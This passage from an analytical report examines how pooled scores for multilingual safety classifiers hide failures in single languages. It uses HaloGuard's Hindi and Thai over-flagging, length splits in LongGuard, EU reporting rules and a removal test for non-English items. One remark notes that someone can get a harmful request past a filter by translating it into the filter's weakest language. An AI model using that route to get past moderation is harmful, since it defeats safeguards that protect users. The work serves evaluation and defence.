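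Suppose a classifier is 85% accurate in English and flags every text in any other language, so in use it would block any Spanish speaker who asked for a recipe. If 30% of the test items are non-English and all of those are harmful, it gets every one of them right. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 100% = 89.5%, 4.5 points higher than its accuracy in English alone.

Other measures change in different ways. The table below assumes 2,000 items, 1,400 of them in English. Half the English items are harmful, and in English the FPR and FNR are both 15% and the AUC is 0.92. The table also assumes that every non-English item gets the same very high score.

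| | English items only | Plus 600 foreign items, all harmful | Plus 600 foreign items, half safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 89.5% | 74.5% |
| F1 | 85.0% | 91.9% | 77.8% |
| FPR | 15.0% | 15.0% | 40.5% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

When all the foreign items are harmful, accuracy, F1 and AUC rise. The FPR doesn't change, because there are no safe foreign items to flag wrongly, so checking it wouldn't reveal the failure. When half the foreign items are safe, the failure is obvious on every measure.

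*HaloGuard 1.0* describes an early version that was nearly this crude and flagged almost all harmless Chinese text. Test sets with only harmful items are also common. Kumar and colleagues report recall on eight collections, and a program that flagged everything would score 100 on all of them. The best average in their table is 81.3.

Overall accuracy is the average of English and non-English accuracy, weighted by each portion's share of the items. Adding a non-English portion with share w to an English benchmark therefore changes overall accuracy by w times the gap between the two (non-English minus English). The score rises whenever the classifier is more accurate on the non-English items, whatever the reason. A good classifier would show the same rise if the translated items were easy, so the rise alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

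### What HaloGuard's 86.1 is made of

*HaloGuard 1.0* gives results by language group for its two models, which have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The smaller model has a multilingual F1 of 86.1, close to its English F1 of 87.1. The second column of the table below is an inference, explained under the table.

| Group | Languages, as inferred | FPR | FNR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 22.1 | 0.3 | 87.1 |
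| CJK | Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 | 86.4 |
| Indic | Hindi | 68.5 | 5.8 | 66.2 |
| Arabic-script | Arabic | 22.9 | 2.0 | 85.9 |
| European / Semitic | Ten European languages | 16.2 | 1.0 | 89.8 |
| Southeast Asian | Thai | 62.7 | 8.7 | 66.6 |
| Published average | All 17 | 23.9 | 1.9 | 86.1 |

These figures fit PolyGuardPrompts much better than the developers' own 46-language data, which the developers say they used for the test. Weighting each group by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts gives an average F1 of 86.1 and an average FPR of 23.9 for the smaller model, and 88.0 and 19.2 for the larger one, all matching the published values. The only mismatch is the smaller model's FNR, which comes out at 1.8 instead of 1.9, and rounding in the group figures can explain that.

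Weighting the groups by the number of languages in HaloGuard's own data instead would give an F1 of 81.0 (author's arithmetic). Those data also include seven African languages that have no row in the table and don't appear in PolyGuardPrompts. The evidence for this reading is strong, but it remains an inference because the developers don't confirm it.

Elsewhere, *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the smaller model scores 86.1 on both PolyGuardPrompts and the developers' own test, and that the larger model scores 88.0 on both. The developers find it reassuring that two evaluations built from different English sources are "converging on the same aggregate". If the two evaluations are really one, the matching scores don't support that argument.

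PolyGuardPrompts is also not an entirely fresh test for this classifier, because the developers scored their model on it at every major training iteration and adjusted the mix of training data in response. As far as the report describes, they never trained on its items.

The averages depend heavily on what counts as one unit. All the figures below are F1 scores, and a dagger marks the author's arithmetic.

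| What the average covers | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| English alone | 87.1 | 90.3 |
| All 17 languages, equally | 86.1 | 88.0 |
| The 16 non-English languages, equally | 86.0† | 87.8† |
| The six groups, equally | 80.3† | 82.4† |
| All languages except Hindi and Thai | 88.7† | 90.7† |
| The worst language | 66.2 | 67.0 |

For the smaller model, the English score and the non-English average differ by about one point. That average combines ten European languages, which score higher than English, with Hindi and Thai, which score about 20 points lower. Weighting the groups equally raises the share of Hindi and Thai in the average from about an eighth to a third and lowers the average by nearly six points.

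The Hindi result is worse than its F1 of 66.2 suggests. About 43% of the prompts are harmful, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 60. The classifier wrongly flags roughly 670 of about 980 safe Hindi prompts (author's arithmetic). A shift in scores can't fully explain this, because it would raise one error rate and lower the other, and both are higher in Hindi than in English. The classifier is worse at telling harmful prompts from safe ones in Hindi, so a separate Hindi threshold would reduce false alarms only by increasing misses.

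*HaloGuard 1.0* discusses the Hindi and Thai results openly and calls over-flagging there the most concrete target for the next version. However, it compares the groups with the wrong English figures. For the smaller model, the text uses an English FPR of 4.3 and FNR of 9.5, which are averages on seven separate English benchmarks. The table gives an English FPR of 22.1 and FNR of 0.3.

The conclusions depend on which English figures are used. According to the text, safe prompts in European languages trigger false alarms about four times as often as English ones, and every group has fewer misses than English. Compared with the table's English row, the European languages have fewer false alarms, while Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic have about as many. Every group also has more misses than English. So over-flagging is mostly confined to Hindi and Thai, and the apparently lower miss rates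 in other languages come from comparing different test sets. For the larger model, the text uses an English F1 of 97.3, where the table has 90.3.

The paper's own breakdown of its training data contradicts one of its explanations for the weak results in Indic and Southeast Asian languages, which is that they have the smallest shares of harmful examples, at 28.7% and 30.1%. The shares are smaller for the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group (25.4%), the European group (26.7%) and the Arabic-script group (27.7%), all of which did far better. Two other explanations are still possible: the researchers held back more data in the weaker languages, and they lost more of it to translators' refusals.

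If the rows come from PolyGuardPrompts, the "Indic" group contains only Hindi and the "Southeast Asian" group contains only Thai. The results then don't cover Tamil, Bengali, Vietnamese or Indonesian, although the group names suggest they do.

### Alternatives to a mean

The most direct alternative is to report the score for the worst language. A developer can't raise this score by adding European languages or by improving the classifier's performance in English. It also gives users a minimum, since the classifier did at least this well in every language tested.

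The drawback of a worst-slice score is that it depends entirely on one language and on the measure used to pick it. HaloGuard's larger model has a better worst F1 than its smaller one (67.0, up from 66.2) but a higher worst FNR (12.0%, up from 8.7%). Bad translations in one language can also determine the whole score.

Chance affects the worst-language score more than it affects a mean. If a classifier's true accuracy were 90% in all 17 languages, and each language had its own test of 100 items, the worst result would typically be around 85%. Adding more languages lowers that figure further, so a developer who tests in 40 languages looks worse than one who tests in four, which discourages broader testing. Worst-language scores are therefore only comparable when the set of languages is the same.

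The power mean raises each score to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. With a negative p, low scores count for more, so the result falls between the minimum and the ordinary mean. For HaloGuard's smaller model and p = −5, the 17 scores give 83.1, compared with an ordinary mean of 86.1 (author's arithmetic). The power mean still takes every language into account, but the choice of p is arbitrary, and few readers would know what a score of 83.1 means. There is some precedent for combining scores more carefully than by averaging. According to Hanu and Thewlis, Jigsaw's 2019 contest on unintended bias in comments about particular identities used a metric that combined several AUCs to balance overall performance.

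Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and Swedish around ten million, but each counts for one seventeenth of the PolyGuardPrompts average. Weighting languages by their number of speakers would make the Hindi failure stand out, but it would also make a total failure in Swedish almost invisible. Speaker counts don't measure how many people use a language with a chatbot, since many Hindi speakers also speak English and may use that instead.

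An operator usually cares more about its own traffic than the benchmark's. Suppose 70% of the safe prompts it receives are in English, 20% in Hindi and 10% in Thai. If those prompts resemble the benchmark's, it should expect the smaller HaloGuard model to flag about 35% of them (0.7 × 22.1% + 0.2 × 68.5% + 0.1 × 62.7%), compared with the published average of 23.9%. Only the operator can do this calculation, because traffic differs between services, and it can do so only if the developer publishes error rates by language. F1 scores by language aren't enough, because overall F1 isn't a weighted average of them.

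Traffic weights can also hide damage that has already happened. If a classifier blocks two thirds of harmless Hindi prompts, many Hindi speakers will leave or switch to English. Hindi's share of traffic then falls, and the weighted score improves even though the classifier hasn't changed.

Weighting languages by traffic works much better for the FPR than for the FNR. People with ordinary requests write in whatever language suits them, but someone trying to get a harmful request past a filter can machine-translate it into the language where the filter is weakest, and past traffic is a poor guide to that choice. The FNR in the worst language is therefore more relevant than a traffic-weighted average. HaloGuard's smaller model misses 8.7% of harmful prompts in Thai, its worst language, compared with 1.9% on average.

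## Why results are split by length, difficulty or category but not by language

Readers need error rates for each language to find a classifier's worst language or to weight its errors by an operator's traffic. Developers often publish results by text length, attack type or harm category instead. They have some good reasons, but most of these are reasons to avoid very fine splits, not a split by language.

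### What six recent reports split by

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tests what happens when a harmful passage sits inside a long text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google detects requests for help with cyberattacks using probes, which are small classifiers that take a chat model's internal activations as input instead of the text. The chat model in this study is Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table compares these two studies with four other recent reports on classifiers.

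| Report | Main splits | What it shows about language |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Text length, position of the harmful passage, type of filler, prompt or response | Chinese, but only as filler text |
| Kramár and colleagues | Context length, number of turns, hard negatives, attack type | No language among the nine error rates |
| *SingGuard* | Text or image, prompt or response, dataset, change of policy | One set of prompt scores per multilingual dataset |
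| Singh and colleagues | Capability, benchmark, policy domain | An average in the main table, and single languages for two benchmarks in an appendix |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | Benchmark | Both error rates and F1 for six language groups |
| Mistral's model card for Shieldstral | Prompts, responses and refusals | One figure per multilingual benchmark |

Two of the six reports publish scores by language or language group. Six reports are too few to show how common this is.

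Kramár and colleagues chose their splits to match the problems they were trying to solve. Four of their nine error rates are false positive rates for ordinary short prompts, hard negatives (harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones), multi-turn conversations, and long inputs from random traffic. The other five are false negative rates for different kinds of attack. Training a probe on long inputs would have raised their training costs more than tenfold, so they needed to know whether a probe trained on short inputs would still work on long ones. Existing probe designs did not, so they built new ones. No comparable decision in the study depended on language.

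*SingGuard* reports results by dataset, not by language. According to a caption, several competing models reach high precision by flagging too little non-English text, but the table doesn't show which languages are affected. A reader can make a rough check by comparing each model's English score on WildGuardMix with its score on PolyGuardPrompts, which is a translation of the WildGuardMix test prompts. Qwen3-VL-235B, a general model that reads text and images, seems to have a serious language problem: its F1 is 72.6 in English and 34.0 on PolyGuardPrompts, where it catches only 21% of the harmful prompts. Gemini 3 Pro goes from 75.1 to 77.4 and shows no sign of such a problem. Kumar and colleagues relabelled the prompts for PolyGuardPrompts, so a difference of two or three points means little, but relabelling can't explain a drop of almost 39 points.

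The appendix tables from Singh and colleagues are more direct but incomplete. For PolyGuardPrompts, the tables include only NVIDIA's classifier and Gemma 3-4B, the model it was trained from. A comparison with Qwen3Guard in individual languages is available only for the other benchmark, LinguaSafe, which has results for seven languages.

### A length split that changed the verdict

Chen and colleagues took labelled prompts and responses from 17 safety benchmarks and padded each with English Wikipedia text to one of eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words. They varied the position of the labelled text and used either random or related articles as padding. They ran the resulting 30,400 items through 13 classifiers, two of them in both a strict and a loose mode, which gave 15 sets of results.

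Average recall on harmful items fell by 50 points between the shortest and the longest texts. The paper reports that the share of safe items correctly passed also fell, by 1.3 points on average, but the 15 rows of its table average to a rise of 1.3 points (author's arithmetic). It also describes the fall in recall as monotonic, although recall rises slightly for three classifiers at the longest lengths.

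Here is the recall of five of the classifiers on harmful items, in percent.

| Classifier | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4 | 63.3 | 44.5 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 |

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard ranks sixth of the 15 on the shortest texts and first on the longest. WildGuard ranks fourth on the shortest texts but catches only about one harmful item in a thousand on the longest, partly because about 40% of its outputs at that length contain no readable verdict. The researchers counted those outputs as errors.

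An overall score would hide most of the difference between short and long texts. Six of the classifiers have an average F1 of 64.9 on the whole test, but 82.7 on the shortest texts and 40.2 on the longest.

To find the cause, the researchers also built long texts by repeating the harmful passage. Recall on these texts fell from 85% to 68%, counting each of the 13 models once, but it fell from 76% to 25% when the filler was Wikipedia. So most of the loss with Wikipedia filler comes from the harmful passage making up a smaller share of the text, and the rest comes from length itself.

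The length split also suggested a remedy. The researchers cut long inputs into pieces, with the piece size based on the input's length. They classified each piece separately and flagged the whole input if any piece was classified as harmful. This raised the average F1 of the six classifiers from 64.9 to 82.0, but also raised the FPR from 17% to 29%.

The test makes false alarms on long texts less likely than they would be in ordinary use, which weakens the results on safe items. The researchers used Wikipedia text as filler and dropped every piece that any of a group of classifiers flagged. They drew that group from the classifiers they were testing, so several of those had already passed all the filler as safe.

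Language plays only a small part in the study. In a separate check with 800 passages, the researchers replaced the English filler with conversations, code or Chinese Wikipedia text. With Chinese filler, the average recall of six classifiers fell from 71.7% to 38.7%. The paper concludes that the effect generalises across languages, but only the filler changed language, and the harmful passages came from the same pool as before. The check therefore doesn't show how well any classifier finds harmful Chinese text, at any length.

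### Likely reasons for leaving language out

Splitting results by length takes only a word count, and harm categories usually come with the labels, but splitting by language requires a record of each item's language, which some datasets lack. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a corpus in which every training and evaluation record is tagged with its language, but the 10,451 test records are untagged "by design". According to the paper, the tags let anyone audit a build by language later, which is a reason to tag the test records too.

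Missing language tags are a poor reason not to split results for translated items by language, because developers choose the target language of every translation and can record it with almost no effort. PolyGuardPrompts has the same number of pairs in each of its 17 languages, and splitting its results by language needs no extra work.

Missing language tags are a bigger problem in text collected from real users. A language detector can supply them, but its errors can distort the results for a language with few items. Suppose a test set has 9,800 English items and 200 Portuguese ones, all harmful, and the detector recognises all the Portuguese but also mistakes 1% of the English for it. It then labels 298 items as Portuguese, a third of which are English. If the classifier catches 90% of the English items and 50% of the Portuguese ones, its measured recall in Portuguese is about 63%, which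 hides a third of the gap between the two languages.

A better reason not to split results by language is that each cell would contain few items. Chen and colleagues had 30,400 items, which is a lot for a safety benchmark, but each further split reduces the number per cell. The table shows the average number of items per cell if the splits were even (author's arithmetic). The last split, by language, is hypothetical and assumes the items came in 17 languages.

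| Split by | Number of cells | Items per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Length (8) | 8 | 3,800 |
| and label (2) | 16 | 1,900 |
| and prompt or response (2) | 32 | 950 |
| and type of filler (2) | 64 | 475 |
| and position (5) | 320 | 95 |
| and language (17) | 5,440 | 5.6 |

Five or six items are too few to estimate an error rate, and keeping 95 in every cell would take 516,800 items. But the cells are this small only because the items are split by language after four other splits. The same 30,400 items split by language alone would give almost 1,800 per language. Splitting them by language, length and label would still leave about 112 per cell, enough to spot a large failure, though with wide error bars.

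Developers also accept far smaller groups when they split results by category. *HaloGuard 1.0* argues that results for each subcategory help to locate a classifier's failures. The corpus has 2,940 subcategories, so the test set averages fewer than four records per subcategory. An even split of the test set across its 47 languages, including English, would give about 220 records per language (author's arithmetic).

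Some test sets are only in English, so their results can't be split by language. The result then applies only to English, and the developer should say so. This explanation may not apply to the Gemini probes, because Kramár and colleagues measured false alarms partly on user traffic with personal details removed. People use Gemini in many languages, so unless the researchers filtered that traffic by language, some of it is probably not in English.

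Other gaps occur in languages that a developer doesn't support. The PolyGuardPrompts table from Singh and colleagues covers 12 of the benchmark's 17 languages, apparently the 12 in which NVIDIA trained the classifier. It omits Czech, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Swedish. A developer can reasonably decline to promise good results in those languages, but the classifier still returns a verdict on a Polish prompt, and an operator with Polish users needs to know how often that verdict is wrong. Leaving these languages out doesn't clearly make the classifier look better, because on LinguaSafe it does no worse in Vietnamese and Russian, both outside its training set, than in English.

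Cost matters when building a new test, but hardly at all when splitting an existing test's results by language. Once a classifier has labelled all the items in PolyGuardPrompts, computing a separate error rate for each of the 17 languages takes a few lines of code. Four measures in 17 languages make 68 figures per model, which is too many for a main table comparing a dozen models, but an appendix or a downloadable file has room for them. Publishing the classifier's label for every item would be better still, because readers could then split the results however they wanted.

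Long texts are harder to test in many languages. The items in the main test by Chen and colleagues average 8,160 words, so each classifier has to process about 250 million words. Repeating the test in 17 languages would bring this to 4.2 billion (author's arithmetic). The researchers would also need harmless filler in each language, and they couldn't rely on classifiers to check that it is harmless in languages where classifiers work badly.

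A developer might also leave out results for a language its classifier handles poorly to make the product look better. None of the six reports contains direct evidence of this, and *HaloGuard 1.0* is a counterexample because it includes its worst results.

### Why other splits can't stand in for language

If the non-English items are concentrated in one length band or category, a language failure will look like a weakness in that band or category. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate in English and 60% accurate in every other language, whatever the length of the text. The test has 1,500 short items, 100 of them non-English, and 500 long items, 400 of them non-English. Accuracy is 88% on the short items and 66% on the long ones. A developer who saw only these two figures would start working on long texts, although length has no effect on this classifier's accuracy.

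A breakdown by length can also hide the failure completely. If 10% of the items in every length band are non-English, the same classifier scores 87% in each band. To separate the effect of length from the effect of language, the developer has to compare long and short texts within English, then English and non-English texts of similar length. Most benchmarks can fill the four cells this requires, which are short and long texts in English and non-English.

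Harm categories have the same weakness when a benchmark combines several sources. If most of the hate speech comes from a multilingual collection and most of the malware requests come from an English one, a low score on hate speech may be due to language rather than the type of harm. A parallel benchmark avoids this problem because each language is equally common in every category, but a failure in one language then lowers every category's score slightly and is hard to notice in any of them.

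Splits by difficulty depend on how "hard" is defined. Kramár and colleagues' hard negatives are requests close to the line between cyberattack and defence, so their difficulty is a property of the request. Other developers might instead collect the items that an existing model gets wrong, and then an ordinary Hindi prompt counts as hard if the model wrongly flags it. If the Indic row in *HaloGuard 1.0* is Hindi, the paper's smaller model wrongly flags 68.5% of safe Hindi prompts and 22.1% of safe English ones. Collecting that model's errors from equal numbers of safe Hindi and English prompts would give a "hard" set that is about 76% Hindi (author's arithmetic). A poor score on that set would look like a weakness on borderline requests, even though the weakness is mostly on Hindi.

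Length isn't directly comparable across languages either. Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so a word count depends on the software that divides up the text. Many tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, were trained mainly on English text and need more tokens for the same message in a language such as Thai or Hindi. So a translated document can fall into a longer length band than its original.

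The same text can take more tokens in one language than in another, and this can affect error rates. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes checking long inputs in overlapping windows and flagging the whole input if any window looks harmful. With windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048, an input of 10,000 tokens needs four windows. If the same document takes 20,000 tokens in another language, it needs nine. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless windows and its errors are independent. The chance of a false alarm is then about 8% for the original and 17% for the translation (author's arithmetic), even though the classifier is equally accurate on each window in both languages. A table split by token count would show this as an effect of length. The problem is much smaller for single prompts, since the median translation in HaloGuard's corpus is only 51 tokens long.

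### The EU's rule for large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires some companies to report the accuracy of their automated content moderation by language. Under Article 15, online services must publish regular reports on how they moderate content, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated tools they use. Under Article 42, very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these indicators down by each official language of the member states.

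Large platforms can't easily claim that they have too little data to report results for each language, because they make huge numbers of moderation decisions in most of these languages. Maltese and Irish may be exceptions. Platforms also can't meet the duty by reporting one average for Europe, the way a classifier developer can report one average in a benchmark table.

Neither article defines accuracy, which weakens the rule. A platform could, for example, report how many of its automated removals it reversed after an appeal. That figure covers only false positives that users contested, and leaves out harmful posts that the tool missed. It would also make the tool look good in any language whose speakers rarely appeal, perhaps because the appeal form isn't available in it.

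The duty also doesn't cover a company that only publishes a safety classifier for others to use. And it doesn't require figures for Hindi or Thai, the two languages in which HaloGuard's classifiers appear to over-flag most, because neither is an official language of a member state.

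## Testing whether the non-English portion moves the headline score

The removal test recomputes the headline score without the non-English items and compares the two scores. Anyone who has the classifier's output for every item can run it in minutes, and sometimes a published table is enough. The test measures how much the non-English items affect the headline score, but readers can easily mistake this for a measure of how well the classifier works in other languages.

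### The procedure and its formula

1. Tag the language of every item.
2. Count the items by language and by label, safe or harmful.
3. Score all the items, then only the English ones.
4. Report the non-English share of the test set, the score on the non-English portion alone, and the shift, which is the English-only score minus the headline score.

Take an invented test of 1,000 items, 900 in English and 100 in other languages, with half of each group harmful.

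| | Harmful / safe | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 450 / 450 | 20 | 25 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Non-English | 50 / 50 | 38 | 2 | 60.0% | 37.5% |
| All items | 500 / 500 | 58 | 27 | 91.5% | 91.2% |

Removing the non-English items raises accuracy from 91.5% to 95%, a shift of 3.5 points. If w is the non-English share, E the English accuracy and N the non-English accuracy, the headline is the weighted mean (1 − w) × E + w × N. Subtracting that from E leaves

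shift = w × (E − N),

which here is 0.10 × (95 − 60) = 3.5. A negative shift means that the non-English items were propping up the score.

In this example, removing the non-English items lowers the false negative rate from 11.6% to 4.4% but barely changes the false positive rate, which goes from 5.4% to 5.6%. So the classifier's problem outside English is missed harm, which the accuracy figures alone wouldn't reveal. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), two chat models became less safe outside English in different ways. The paper reports harmful answers and needless refusals separately because one pooled score would have hidden the difference.

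Counting by label also lets you correct F1 when the non-English portion has a different share of harmful items. Suppose a classifier has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20% in every language. Its 900 English items are 20% harmful, and its 100 non-English items are all harmful. F1 is 77.8% on the whole set and 72.7% on the English items. The correction keeps the English error rates but recomputes F1 as if 28% of the English items were harmful, as in the full set. The corrected English F1 is also 77.8%, so the shift is zero.

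### When the language tags are wrong

A translated benchmark's Thai file may still contain English that the translator left unchanged. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* excluded items flagged as untranslated, which removed 370 combinations of model, item and language.

Language tags for text collected from users usually come from automatic detectors. Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) tested eight of these on several kinds of text in *DIVERS-Bench*. GlotLID, the best on average, has an F1 of 93.3 on professionally translated sentences but 71.8 on tweets, and ConLID drops from 94.1 to 59.2. Chatbot prompts are often more like tweets than professional translations. But these figures probably overstate the problem for a removal test, because they also count confusions between two non-English languages. An item in Spanish that is tagged as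 Portuguese still counts as non-English.

Sentences that mix languages are a more serious problem. Ojo and colleagues checked each tool's two most likely languages against the two languages present. The best result on any of the ten language pairs was 16%, for Basque and Spanish. On Hindi mixed with English (Hinglish), every tool found both languages in less than 1% of the sentences. The tools often found one of the two, with a strong bias towards dominant languages such as English, so many Hinglish prompts would probably end up in the English portion.

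Such errors make the shift look smaller. If 30 of the 100 non-English items in the invented test are tagged as English, and the classifier is 60% accurate on those too, accuracy on the items tagged English is 93.9%. The shift is then 2.4 points instead of 3.5. The simplest precaution is to put short, mixed or doubtful items in a separate group and run the test twice, once without them and once with them. Here that would give a range of 2.4 to 3.5 points without anyone having to assign a single language to a Hinglish prompt.

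### What a small shift leaves open

A classifier with 93% overall accuracy on 1,000 items makes 70 errors. If 5% of the items are non-English, it could have misclassified all 50 of them, leaving 20 errors on the 950 English items and an English accuracy of 97.9%. Or all 70 errors could be on English items, which would make English accuracy 92.6% and non-English accuracy 100%. The overall score and the non-English share therefore narrow English accuracy to a range of about five points, but non-English accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

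The shift in this case can't exceed 4.9 points, however badly the classifier does outside English. More generally, the shift can't exceed the non-English share, because no accuracy gap exceeds 100 points. If 1% of the items are non-English, a developer can truthfully report that removing them changes accuracy by half a point, even though the gap between English and non-English accuracy is 50 points. Readers can recover the gap by dividing the shift by the share, but they can learn very little from a shift published without the share.

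Removing a large non-English portion can leave the headline score unchanged even when the classifier fails in one of the languages removed. A classifier might be 90% accurate in English, 98% in five other languages and 50% in a sixth. The six average 90%, the same as English, so removing them doesn't change the overall score. Something like this happened with the smaller HaloGuard model, whose good scores in European languages nearly cancel out its poor ones in what appear to be Hindi and Thai.

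So a small shift is good evidence that the headline score would have been about the same on an English-only test, but it isn't evidence that the classifier works in other languages.

### Working from published figures

Outsiders seldom have the item-level verdicts, but they can still narrow down the non-English accuracy. The lower limit comes from assigning as many errors as possible to the non-English items, and the upper limit from assigning as few as possible. With overall accuracy A,

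lower limit = (A − (1 − w)) / w, or 0 if that is negative,

upper limit = A / w, or 100% if that is larger.

The lower limit is above zero only when the overall error rate is smaller than the non-English share. This table shows the method applied to a few cases.

| What the developer publishes | Possible non-English accuracy |
|---|---|
| 93% overall, 5% non-English | 0 to 100% |
| 93% overall, 30% non-English | 77 to 100% |
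| 91.5% overall, 95.0% in English, 10% non-English | 59 to 61% |
| 92% overall, 95% in English, 10% non-English | 55 to 75% |

The last two rows could describe the same classifier with different rounding. With a 10% share, any error in the overall figure becomes ten times as large in the result, so an extra decimal place in that figure is quite useful, even if it looks like false precision in a headline.

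The same limits apply to error rates and to single languages, provided w is the share of the relevant items. HaloGuard's smaller model has an average FNR of 1.9% over what appear to be 17 equally sized language subsets. If every miss were in one language, its FNR would be about 32% (author's arithmetic), so no language can have a higher FNR than that. The highest actual figure is 8.7%. The average FPR of 23.9% sets no such limit, because even if one language had an FPR of 100%, the other 16 would still need many false alarms to produce that average.

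A reader who has only an overall F1 and a non-English share should ask the developer for the error rates, because F1 doesn't average this way.

### Reweighting to expected traffic

An operator can recalculate the overall score using the non-English share it expects in its own traffic. The classifier with 95% accuracy in English and 60% elsewhere scores 91.5% on the benchmark's mix, but 84.5% if 30% of the traffic is non-English and 77.5% if half is.

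This can also reverse a choice between two products. Suppose a rival is 92% accurate in English and 80% in other languages. It trails by 90.8% to 91.5% on the full benchmark and by three points with the non-English items removed, so the removal test gives no reason to prefer it. But the rival is more accurate overall when more than about 13% of traffic is non-English. This break-even share is often more useful than either score, because an operator may not know its exact language mix but can usually tell whether the non-English share is above or below 13%.

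The calculation assumes that a classifier's accuracy in each language carries over from the benchmark to real traffic, and that both have a similar balance of safe and harmful prompts. Ordinary traffic is mostly harmless, so reweighting the false positive and false negative rates separately is safer than reweighting accuracy.

AUC needs more care, because pooled AUC also compares items across languages. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) prove that one scoring method can beat another in every group and in every mix of two groups, yet lose when three groups are mixed. In a version of their example where the groups are languages, classifier A gives safe items in three languages scores of 4, 8 and 12, and harmful items in the same languages scores of 5, 9 and 13. It separates safe from harmful items perfectly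 within each language, but its scores across languages mostly reflect which language an item is in. Classifier B has an AUC of 0.708 whatever the mix.

| Languages in equal parts | AUC of A | AUC of B |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 0.708 |
| Two | 0.75 | 0.708 |
| Three | 0.667 | 0.708 |

An operator that uses a single threshold for all three languages has a reason to prefer B, but an operator that sets a separate threshold for each language should choose A.

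Reversals also occur in real data. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods of estimating which of a language model's 11,019 answers on four tasks were wrong. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method beat the other on held-out data in all four tasks but lost under some mix of them. Converting each method's scores to ranks within each task, which gives the method roughly the same spread of scores in every task, removed all 66 reversals. The study grouped uncertainty scores by task, so its count is weak evidence of how often safety classifiers would change rank when the language mix changes.

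According to the study, the range of language mixes must also come from outside the data. If an operator tries several traffic forecasts and reports the one that favours its current supplier, the result is still skewed, by the choice of forecast instead of the benchmark's language mix.

### Comparison with a classifier that flags everything

A score on the non-English portion is hard to interpret without the score of a program that ignores the text. If a share h of the items is harmful, a program that flags everything has an F1 of 2h / (1 + h). In the invented test, half the non-English items are harmful, so this program would have an F1 of 66.7% on them, far above the classifier's 37.5%.

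However, F1 is a harsh measure for a classifier that errs by missing harm. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of safe items passed, so a classifier that flags everything or nothing scores 50%. The invented classifier catches 24% of the harmful non-English items and passes 96% of the safe ones, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 60%, a little better than either.

Real classifiers can score even closer to a constant answer. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) covers implicit hate, which is hateful text without the obvious slurs or other hateful words, in several languages, and includes harmless texts for contrast. Balanced accuracy ranges from 0.54 to 0.84 for an 8-billion-parameter guard model and from 0.54 to 0.87 for PolyGuard, the classifier released with PolyGuardPrompts. Individual native speakers score between 0.70 and 0.99 on the same cases. The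 task is therefore hard even for people in some languages, but 0.54 is barely above the 0.5 that a constant answer would score.

The comparison is no help when every non-English item is harmful, because always flagging then scores 100%.

### Rankings and pass marks

A three-point shift may not matter to a buyer if every classifier shifts by the same amount, but it does matter if the buyer requires 93% accuracy, because the invented classifier scores 95% without the non-English items and 91.5% with them. It makes sense to repeat the removal for every classifier being compared and to check each result against any pass mark that applies.

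*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderators built from seven others, already includes a similar removal test. It drops each source benchmark in turn and recomputes the ranking of five systems. It also checks whether each system still leans the same way, towards false alarms or towards misses, and whether dedicated guard models still raise fewer false alarms than general ones. Dropping each language in turn, instead of each source benchmark, would give the test described here.

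Removing items from a benchmark usually leaves most of the ranking intact but can reorder systems that were nearly tied. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026), researchers rescored language models on the half of each benchmark that least favoured any one family of models. Between 2.5% and 4.2% of all comparisons between families reversed. Among near-ties on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, 33.8% reversed, but random subsets of the same benchmark reversed them about as often. On the other four benchmarks, near-ties reversed more often than under random removal. If two close classifiers swap places after the non-English items are removed, the cause may therefore be language or simply the shorter test. Removing the same number of items at random from the full benchmark is an easy way to find out which is more likely.

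A stable ranking on the whole test also doesn't identify the best system for one language. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which tests regional knowledge rather than safety, rankings in single languages mostly follow the overall ranking, but the overall leader is not always the best model in a given language. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) compares six language models as judges in eight languages, and 7 of the 15 pairs swap order between languages, sometimes by wide margins. GPT-4o leads GPT-5.4 by 36 points in English and trails it by 11 in Spanish.

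Choices other than language can also reorder a leaderboard. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue in *SafetyRepro* that verdicts like "A is safer than B" depend on test settings that benchmark papers describe too loosely.

### A published case: AIR-BENCH Live

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) gives enough information for a reader to run the removal test. The benchmark tests 14 chat models, not classifiers, on harmful prompts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. GPT-5.4-mini scores each answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. Each language has 670 prompts, two for each of 335 kinds of risk, and the translations come from another language model.

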